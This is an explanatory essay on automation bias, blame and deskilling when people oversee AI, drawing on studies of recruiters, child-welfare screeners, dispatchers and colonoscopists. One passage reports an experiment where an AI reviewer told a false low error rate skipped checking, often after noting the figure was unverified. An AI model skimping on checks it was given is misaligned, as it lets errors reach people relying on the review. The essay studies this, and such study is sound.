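If the AI makes fewer errors, the right-hand side shrinks and the person stops sooner. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works this out with a formula from search theory. If a record contains an error, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k), where k is the average time that it takes to find one. Let q be the AI's error rate and b the value of a catch, measured in minutes of the checker's time. The best checking time is then

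V = k × ln(q × b / k),

or zero if q is below k / b.

Suppose Nora needs two minutes on average to find an error, and catching one is worth 2,000 minutes of checking to her. She should stop checking altogether once the AI's error rate falls to 0.1%.

| AI's error rate | Minutes per record | Catch rate | Errors missed per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 99% | 1 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 90% | 1 |
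| 0.2% | 1.4 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 1 |

The last column never changes. As the AI improves, Nora saves time, but the number of serious cases that get through doesn't fall until the AI is so good that she has stopped checking. Her catch rate falls from 99% to 50% and then to zero. A service that saw only the falling catch rate might accuse her of deference when she was responding sensibly to a better AI.

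The result depends heavily on the stakes. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and fixing a missed one takes ten hours, so checking isn't worthwhile below an error rate of about 0.85%. By that standard, nobody should check an AI that is wrong once in 500 times. With the same five minutes, checking that AI is worthwhile only if catching an error is worth more than about 42 hours of work. Catching a heart attack is surely worth that to the helpline, but Nora decides how long to look, and she might value it differently.

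She also has to know how often the AI is wrong. If the true rate is 1% and she believes it is 0.2%, she spends 1.4 minutes on each record instead of 4.6, and misses five errors per 1,000 records instead of one. A log of minutes worked would make her look more efficient than a nurse who knew the true rate. She will not easily correct her belief through experience. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, someone would have to check about 3,000 records thoroughly and find no errors.

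Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, not on people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs drafted by another AI. Each brief contained nine figures, and every lookup and missed error had a stated cost. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, 29 of 40 reviews checked nothing, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, every review checked something and no errors got through. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

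The experiment also contradicted part of the model. In nearly every review, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing, whereas the formula predicts a gradual decline in checking. The formula depends on the assumption about how checking finds errors, and Lijo shows that it fails under other assumptions. The prediction that too much trust makes work faster but no more accurate holds under all of these assumptions.

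People are also bad at finding things that are rarely there, which the model leaves out. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Fewer than 1% of the ratings on the Ashby Line's list are wrong.

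### Recruiters and consultants

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international skills survey, so Dell'Acqua knew everyone's real ability. Recruiters received an hourly wage and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and told them how accurate it was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI while learning whether each decision was correct. The main results come from the last 32, for which they received no feedback.

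| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

The recruiters with the 85% AI spent far less time than those with the 75% AI, which fits the model, but they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The weaker AI made people work harder than usual, but there is little sign that the better one made them work less. The number of sections recruiters opened in each application hardly differed between the groups.

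Dell'Acqua's main claim, that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions, has weaker support. The gap of one percentage point on the yes-or-no measure could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06) on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident the recruiters were. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the instructions also used different words for the two AIs, saying that one had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording could explain the difference as well as the numbers could.

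The averages in the table allow a rough estimate of the catch rate, which Dell'Acqua does not report. Each decision was a yes or a no, so a recruiter who rejected wrong advice was automatically right. If a is the AI's accuracy and w the share of its wrong advice that recruiters followed, then

share correct − share who followed the AI = (1 − a) × (1 − 2w).

For the 85% AI, w comes to about 48%, a catch rate of 52%. For the 75% AI it is about 5%, a catch rate of 95%. The second catch rate seems too high for people who got only 72% right unaided, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. If the direction is right, the two groups made similar numbers of mistakes but of very different kinds. Out of 100 applications, recruiters with the better AI let about seven of its errors through and wrongly overruled it 18 times. Those with the weaker AI let through one or two and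 wrongly overruled it 23 times. A helpline would much prefer the second pattern, since a wrong override means an extra phone call and an uncaught error could mean a death. Attention may not fully explain the difference, however, because a better AI might also make mistakes that are harder to see.

Collins draws the opposite lesson and would remove people from simple prediction tasks. The 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, so the recruiters made the results worse. His conclusion follows if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the person knows nothing that the AI doesn't. Neither is true for Nora. She can ring the caller and ask, and without her the line would catch none of the ten serious cases that the AI closes.

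In a later experiment, management consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4, a model from 2023, handled it poorly. According to the figures Lijo reprints, 84.5% of consultants solved it correctly without AI, 70.6% did with GPT-4, and only 60.0% did with GPT-4 and an introduction to using it. Consultants with the AI were also faster than those without it. They may have trusted it too much or decided that an exercise was not worth much checking, but the published data can't separate these two explanations.

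### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

Staff on child-welfare hotlines do a job much closer to Nora's, and they have been harder to mislead. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners hear allegations of child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that uses administrative records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be taken into care was 18 or more, the case received a "mandatory" label, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

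The software had a fault that fed it some wrong inputs, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been. Of the cases labelled mandatory, screeners sent 66% for investigation, compared with 57% where the label was a mistake. Screeners were therefore willing to go against the label, even when they had to ask a supervisor, and did so more often when it was wrong.

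Screeners did better still when the score was too low, which is the same kind of error as giving a 1 to a man with an aching jaw. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent nearly 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest, so the screeners had apparently noticed real problems. Scores that were too high misled screeners more. Except in the highest band, they sent overestimated cases for investigation about as often as correctly scored ones.

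A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what working software would have shown, not necessarily one that is wrong about the child. Most of the errors were also small. Even so, the study covers 11,802 real referrals, and the screeners handled a dangerous type of error well. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the screeners had the original call and the full administrative records as well as the score, and that they had learned the job before the software arrived. It is unclear whether people trained alongside the software would do as well.

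A randomised trial in another American county shows how a score can help people who don't follow it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of about five social workers who met each morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of the families, a team could choose to look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care. Teams did so in at least 73% of decisions. The trial had 4,681 observations, and children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

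The teams achieved this by moving investigations towards children who, later hospital records suggest, were at greater risk. They did not investigate more families or send more investigators to children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the score, the teams didn't have to comb through a family's history and could focus more on what had changed since. The gains came mainly from complicated cases, including those the workers had said they were unsure about. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with scores did better than the software would have done alone, the reverse of what happened with the recruiters.

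The social workers had the caller's allegation, which the software did not use, and they had to discuss each decision with colleagues. Nora works through closed contacts alone, and much of what she knows about each caller depends on which questions the intake AI asked. She could get the same benefit if the AI's summary left her more time to think about the odd detail, provided the record included it.

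### Alerts and suggestions that people ignored

Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen made the opposite mistake, sometimes missing cardiac arrests that software had flagged. The software listened to calls and showed an alert when the words suggested a cardiac arrest. In the trial reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), dispatchers saw the alert in a randomly chosen half of the calls that triggered it. The main analysis covers 654 calls in which the patient really had a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests when they saw the alert, recognising 93.1%, compared with 90.5% when they did not see it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.15).

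About 82% of the alerts were false, so ignoring one was usually right. But missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than sending an ambulance unnecessarily. If dispatchers had heeded every alert over the 16 months, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That would have raised the number of ambulances sent by only 2.7%. The trial doesn't establish why dispatchers ignored alerts. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that the software gave no reasons for its alerts. The software also dates from 2018, and dispatchers might trust a more accurate system more.

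A dispatcher who finds that four alerts in five are false learns to distrust the next one, but a nurse like Nora would learn to trust the AI's reassurances because 499 in 500 are sound, even if missing a serious case matters just as much.

Crisis counsellors also made little use of an AI's help. *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 48 counsellors on a Dutch suicide prevention line, 27 of whom could ask a tool for five replies from similar past chats. Not counting greetings and goodbyes, they consulted it 152 times, but only 64 times at a moment when it could help. At other times, they had often already sent their own reply. In those 64 cases, they copied a suggestion 15 times, used parts of one 21 times and wrote something different 28 times. The tool made no significant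 difference to how well counsellors felt they had handled difficult situations. These counsellors did not defer to the tool, but it only suggested wording and never rated a caller as safe. Only 15 of the 40 who first signed up completed any questionnaires, so the researchers had to recruit more people, and the participants may not be typical.

Doctors can also slow down with an AI's help. Lijo summarises a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with AI assistance spent about two minutes longer on each case and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning. We can't tell from these figures how the physicians would have responded to wrong advice, so the figures are weak evidence about automation bias, but they are evidence against the idea that people always use AI to save effort.

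The studies suggest that people resist an AI more when they have their own view of the case. The screeners, dispatchers and counsellors had all heard or read what the caller said, while the recruiters and consultants worked from written material that the AI could judge at least as quickly. This is only a plausible reading, because the jobs differ in many other ways. If it is right, Nora should be fairly unlikely to defer to the AI while she talks to a caller it has passed on, and much more likely to defer when she reads a closed record with a 1 at the top.

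### Developers who supervise software agents

Software developers now oversee AI on a scale that few other workers do, since *agents* can write and change whole programs by themselves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about this work. Besides inspecting finished code, the developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it and watched it run. But they found the code hard to review and settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight. One of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

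A test checks only what somebody thought to test, so code can pass and still be wrong. Nora would take a similar shortcut if she assumed the AI's summary of a contact included everything the caller had mentioned. The developers know more about AI than most responders do, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other people to find oversight harder. However, 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't measure how many errors people miss when they take a shortcut.

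Adding AI can also give people more to check. In 2025 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, introduced an AI reviewer that comments on proposed changes before a person decides whether to accept them. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found that people's proposals then went through faster, while those from automated accounts took longer. The total workload rose because more proposals came in. If an intake AI similarly attracted more contacts to the Ashby Line, the closed list would grow and Nora would give each record less attention, which is when complacency develops. The GitHub results cover time and workload, and don't show whether reviewers caught fewer mistakes.

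### Does agreeing with the AI protect a responder from blame?

None of the people in these studies worked under complaint scoring. It could make deference more attractive by giving responders a reason to agree with the AI even when they doubt it. The argument has four premises:

1. When a contact ends badly, somebody may judge whether the responder was at fault.
2. That person blames a responder less for a bad outcome if she followed the AI than if she overrode it.
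3. The responder knows this.
4. In doubtful cases, she cares enough about blame for it to change her decision.

If all four are true, responders will sometimes follow the AI against their own judgement, and raising the stakes of each complaint will make them do it more often.

The fullest evidence for the argument comes from the economist Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges receive a recommendation based on a defendant's risk score. Very similar defendants on either side of a cutoff received different recommendations, which helped to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk. Judges granted lenient bail more often when the recommendation was lenient. Albright's explanation is that a lenient recommendation protects a judge's reputation, because the judge can point to it if a released defendant is then arrested for a violent crime.

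A lenient recommendation resembles a rating of 1, since a decision-maker can take either as a sign that it is safe to do nothing more. But Albright observed only the judges' decisions, and they may simply have taken the recommendation as advice. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the research, judges overrode the software more often for Black defendants with low or moderate risk than for white ones. A judge who only wanted to avoid blame would have little reason to do that, unless he expected more blame for releasing a Black defendant.

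For helplines, the only support for the second premise is an anecdote from the Kaiser representative who said that nurses lost points after overriding the software. An employer could instead blame Nora more for agreeing with a wrong rating, because catching it was her job. The intake AI's rating protects her only if the supervisor, or the complaint AI, treats it as an excuse.

How much that excuse matters depends on how often people discover mistakes. Suppose a caller has a 10% chance of having a heart attack, and Nora values a clean file at 100, as before. If she rings, she has a 4% chance of getting a complaint on her file, so her expected loss is 4. If she agrees with the AI's rating of 1, her loss depends on whether anyone traces a missed heart attack back to her. Suppose the AI's rating, where it counts as an excuse, cuts the blame by 60%.

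| Chance that a miss is traced to Nora | Expected loss if she agrees, without the excuse | Expected loss if she agrees, with the excuse | Expected loss if she rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 80% | 8 | 3.2 | 4 |

If almost nobody traces a miss, agreeing is already her safer choice, and the excuse adds almost nothing. This is true of closed contacts, where a wrong agreement usually goes unnoticed, as the four cases of agreement and override showed. The excuse changes her safest choice only when misses are likely to be discovered. That is more typical of emergency dispatch, where a family can ask for the recording. People can also shift towards the less visible error without any excuse, as the tennis umpires did when they avoided the more embarrassing mistake with no AI to blame.

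The table leaves out Nora's concern for the caller, and evidence from the hotline in Allegheny County suggests that this kind of concern can be strong. Screeners there refused to investigate a third of the cases labelled mandatory, although each refusal meant asking a supervisor and would have looked terrible if the child had come to harm. If they had decided mainly out of fear of blame, they would hardly ever have refused. However, no AI scored complaints about the screeners, and a supervisor who approved a refusal shared responsibility for it.

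A more basic objection is that accountability can make people check an automated system more carefully. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task and an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. Participants overlooked fewer of the missed events and followed fewer of the wrong instructions when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding them accountable for narrower things, such as how fast they responded, did not bring the same benefit.

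This result contradicts the claim that any kind of accountability makes people defer to the AI. It is compatible with the blame argument as long as the two concern different rules. In the blame argument, someone who follows wrong advice has an excuse, but in the experiment a participant who did so was still wrong, so the only way to look good was to check. If a complaint system rejected that excuse and found every serious miss, Nora would be accountable for accuracy, and this result suggests she would check more.

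The Ashby Line's complaint AI can't do that, because it processes only the cases that somebody complains about. It holds Nora accountable for how people feel after she has dealt with them, which seems closer to the narrower kinds of accountability in the experiment. It also gives her less reason to catch errors. If nine of every ten people she rings turn out to be well, and each of those nine calls has a 4% chance of putting a complaint on her file, she can expect about one such complaint for every three people she helps. Suppose this lowers the value of a catch to her from 2,000 minutes to 500. In the checking model, checking is then no longer worth her time if the AI is wrong less than 0.4% of the time. With an AI that is wrong once in 500 cases, she would go from catching five of the month's ten errors to catching none. She might not think of this as avoiding complaints, since it would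 still be true that "the AI is nearly always right".

The laboratory results may also overstate what an employer can achieve by holding people accountable. In a similar earlier experiment with professional airline pilots, published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling the pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

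## Deskilling: losing the ability to catch the AI's errors

A responder can feel responsible for every rating she leaves unchanged and still miss errors because she no longer recognises them. After some years of working with the intake AI, Nora might read the record of the man with the aching jaw slowly, without thinking about complaints, and notice nothing odd. The service would then fail that caller even if it had already overcome her disengagement and deference.

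### How to tell that a skill has gone

Comparing Nora with herself three years ago is a poor test, because three years of ordinary practice would have changed her too. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a *skilling effect* that allows for this:

skilling effect = average result of people who had the AI until now and have just lost it − average result of the same people if they had never had it.

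Deskilling is a negative skilling effect, and *upskilling* is a positive one. Suppose new responders find 60% of the serious cases in a set of old records. After three years with the intake AI, they find 65% when they work without it, but they would have reached 80% if they had answered every call themselves over that time. The skilling effect is −15 percentage points, even though the responders have improved.

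Nora may do badly without the AI even if she hasn't lost any skill, because she is tired or sees no point in the test. The skilling effect compares results rather than abilities, so it includes any lack of effort that the AI has caused. The line could easily check for low motivation on the day by offering her a day's pay for a good score and seeing whether her score recovers.

Another responder may never have learned that jaw pain can be a sign of a heart attack. If her training failed to teach her this, she would do equally badly whether or not she had worked with AI, so the skilling effect is zero. If the AI took the calls that would have taught her, the effect is negative even though she has lost no skill. Only a test from her first week could show that she never learned the skill rather than lost it. The callers may also have changed. A nurse who gets fewer heart attack calls this winter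 will catch fewer heart attacks even if she is as skilled as before, so a fair test gives everyone the same records.

Nobody can observe the same people both with and without a history of using AI. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose a trial that randomly assigns people to have the AI throughout, never have it, or start or stop using it at different times. Researchers can compare people who have just lost the AI with people who have not yet had it. A trial with T periods needs at least 2T people, one for each pattern. The Ashby Line's twelve responders could cover six periods, but one person per pattern is far too few to tell whether someone has lost skill or just had a bad week. The design also assumes that one person's AI does not affect another person's decisions, which is doubtful among colleagues who share a night shift. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic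 assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use.

### Bainbridge's argument

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating industrial plants might cause this kind of loss. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something has already gone wrong. But operators learn how a plant behaves by running it, and their skills fade without use, so automation removes the practice they need to handle the rare failures.

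Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills from years of running it by hand, and that their successors will not have those skills. Because operators get less practice when a plant is more reliable, the best automation may need the most investment in training.

The argument needs some adjustment for a helpline that sends its responders only escalations. Nora gets plenty of practice with emergencies, probably more per shift than before the AI arrived. But the AI has already scored each one a 3 or a 4, so she no longer has to work out that it is an emergency. She also no longer hears from callers who sound routine, including the few who have an emergency.

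In the earlier example, the intake AI closes 5,000 contacts a month, ten of them serious. Without it, those callers would reach the twelve responders directly. Each responder would speak to about 5,000 of them a year, including about ten whose serious problems seemed minor. She would learn what ordinary indigestion sounds like, and might notice when a caller's story didn't fit. With the AI, she speaks to none of them unless she reopens a record. The closed list gives her some practice, but there she only reads answers to questions the AI chose, with its verdict at the top.

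How much skill the nurse loses depends on what those calls used to teach her. An operator who turns a valve soon sees the gauge move, but an advice nurse who tells a caller to take an antacid rarely finds out what happened to him. She learns little from ten disguised cases a year if she never finds out which calls they were.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), the best-established evidence of such losses comes from aviation. The paper cites a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, in which automation left pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. If responders are like these pilots, Nora would still know how to question a caller about chest pain after years with the AI, but she would be slower to notice that a caller needed those questions.

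### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, a study of colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can analyze the video and mark suspected growths on the screen. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

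*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such an AI in late 2021. From then on, the equipment turned the AI on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared unaided examinations from roughly three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI's arrival, while the doctors were getting used to it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

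| | Unaided, before the AI | Unaided, after the AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In the 734 examinations with the AI on, the rate was 25.3%. The AI therefore seemed to help compared with unaided work in the same months, but doctors using it found adenomas no more often than they had without it in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing aided work with the unaided work of doctors whose skills the AI had already weakened.

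Critics have mostly attacked the comparison between the two periods. The number of examinations, including those done with the AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. This is less certain given why the number rose. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The study counts only these diagnostic examinations, not screening ones, so the doctors' total workload may not have grown much.

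Patients from a waiting list may also have fewer adenomas to find. The patients examined after the AI was introduced were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and a larger share were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, so they could not adjust for those patients' reasons. They also lacked data on how long the doctors spent looking.

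Adenomas per examination fell by 20% and the detection rate by 21%, but the fall in adenomas per examination was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Margondai and colleagues report the further objection that a real loss of skill should have produced a significant fall. This objection is weakened by how closely the two measures agree, and the count of adenomas is the noisier of the two. The figures for advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, are a better reason to doubt that doctors lost skill. Doctors found as many of these as before, but they are so rare that the data are compatible with a rise or a fall of almost half.

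The decline was uneven. The five women doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's decline could be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates before the AI was introduced also lost the most. Some of this could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more typical ones. That would explain why the best results fell furthest, but not why the average fell or why only four doctors improved.

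Osmani also doubts that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks a change of habits is more likely. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, which the Polish researchers cite, people's eyes moved less across the image when an AI was also looking for growths. A doctor who has started to wait for the AI's marker might keep waiting when no marker appears. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call this *skill reallocation*, since doctors who no longer search for every growth can attend to something else. They consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not to settle it.

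The study had no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI. Its result equals the AI's effect on doctors' skill only if the rate would have stayed at 28.4% without the AI, over a winter when the screening programme closed.

### Two later studies that found no loss

Two further studies suggest the opposite. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had an AI, and the researchers matched 2,356 patients from those rooms with 2,356 similar patients from the others. The doctors' unaided detection did not decline over the three years. It kept improving among those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived, and stayed about the same among the rest.

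The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. A steady or rising rate doesn't rule out deskilling as Wang and Baiocchi define it, because doctors who never used the AI might have improved more over three years.

The detection rate also may not show what kind of growth doctors find. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, reports that doctors found large adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. But the assignment of patients to rooms was not random, so sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI. The warning still applies to helplines, because a nurse could reopen as many closed contacts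 as before while getting worse at choosing which ones to reopen.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed at three Norwegian clinics before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Because the Norwegian registry does not use laboratory results, the researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

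| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The apparent gain among less experienced doctors, from 31.9% to 36.3%, disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, because those with higher detection rates had performed most of the examinations in the last phase. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

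In the trial, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their odds at the start, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The less experienced group is harder to judge because three of its seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

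Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing could reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without the AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the marker might fade once the markers are permanently removed. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI, since it did not improve their detection rate.

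Based on these studies, experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a lasting loss of skill within a few months or years, but a temporary loss is possible. Nora is in a worse position because the Ashby Line's AI is there every night, so she has no time without it in which to recover. She also loses more practice than the doctors did. The intake AI deals with 5,000 callers a month whom she never hears, whereas the doctors still examined the whole bowel themselves, with or without a marker on the screen. None of the doctors worked under complaint scoring.

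Responders who join after the AI is introduced are a separate worry, and the little evidence from colonoscopy is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with an AI did better in later examinations than those who learned without one. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Its result also may not carry over to intake, because trainees see what a polyp looks like when the AI points one out, while a new nurse sees nothing of a contact that an intake AI closes.

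### Giving up sooner

The colonoscopy studies looked at experienced professionals but did not randomly assign who had previously used AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that used random assignment, but with 1,222 Americans recruited online instead of experienced professionals. In each experiment, some participants could ask GPT-5, a model from 2025, for help with a series of problems, and others worked alone. The AI had the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone faced the same three final problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

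| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People whose AI was taken away solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although in the second experiment that difference could be due to chance. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants could pass by copying from the AI. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test given before the AI was available, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

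This design comes close to the definition of the skilling effect because it compares randomly assigned groups, one that never had the AI and one that has just lost it. The effect is negative, but "lost skill" may not be the right name for it, since people don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Participants without the AI were better practised, because they had just worked through about a dozen problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Those with the AI were also less willing to try. Skipping explains at most about half of the gap in each experiment, and that assumes they would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest of the gap comes from problems they attempted and got wrong.

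People's performance on the final problems seemed to depend on how they had used the AI. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of these problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the gap may come from other differences between the groups, although they had scored about equally on the initial test.

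Liu and colleagues measured the effect immediately, and it might have disappeared within an hour. Unlike a nurse, their participants had nothing to gain from a right answer and nobody depending on them. But Nora switches many times a night between taking escalated calls with the AI's summary in front of her and reviewing closed records, where the summary may be wrong and she has to think for herself. If a few minutes of ready answers make the next problem seem not worth the effort, even a brief effect could carry over into her review of closed records.

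Research on calculators is a reason not to assume that every tool erodes skill. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They consider it an open question whether AI that composes whole answers will have a different effect.

### AI that comments on the work

An AI can also leave the task to the person and comment on it afterwards. Debt collectors who received daily lists of their mistakes improved, but they kept receiving the lists, so the experiment did not show whether the improvement would last without them. Tanana and colleagues studied beginners in counselling both during and after feedback. They randomly assigned 151 people who were not therapists to practise on ClientBot, a simulated client, with or without automated feedback. The software counted *reflections*, statements in which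 a counsellor restates what the client has said or felt. According to da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*, the share of reflections was 91% higher with feedback than in the comparison group, and still 76% higher after the feedback stopped.

That is a positive skilling effect, at least in the short term and for one technique. The AI predates today's language models, and software also did the scoring. As da Silva and colleagues stress, the figures measure one behaviour, not overall competence. A counsellor can repeat a caller's words back to him and still not notice that he has stopped answering the question about pills.

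In 2025 Ryan Louie and colleagues tested the same idea with a language model and more than 90 novice counsellors, in *Can LLM-simulated practice and feedback upskill human counselors?* All of them practised on an AI patient, and a random half also received AI feedback with suggested alternatives. The group with feedback got better at reflections and questions. The group that only practised did not improve, and its empathy got worse. This bears on Bainbridge's argument too, because giving Nora her routine calls back might do little for her if nobody told her how she had handled them.

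The trial most similar to the Ashby Line's case took place at Protocall Services in Portland, Oregon, which answers calls to 988. People there used to review less than 3% of calls, according to Protocall Services' *A 988 operator, faced with a flood of calls, turns to AI* (2023). The company worked with Lyssn, whose co-founder David Atkins helped build the suicide-risk model that Imel and colleagues tested. The tool, LyssnCrisis, checks whether a counsellor asked the right questions. Its designers also wanted it to flag missed opportunities, such as when a caller hints at wishing never to wake up and the counsellor doesn't follow up. Such feedback could reveal that Tomas no longer follows up on the scripted question about suicide.

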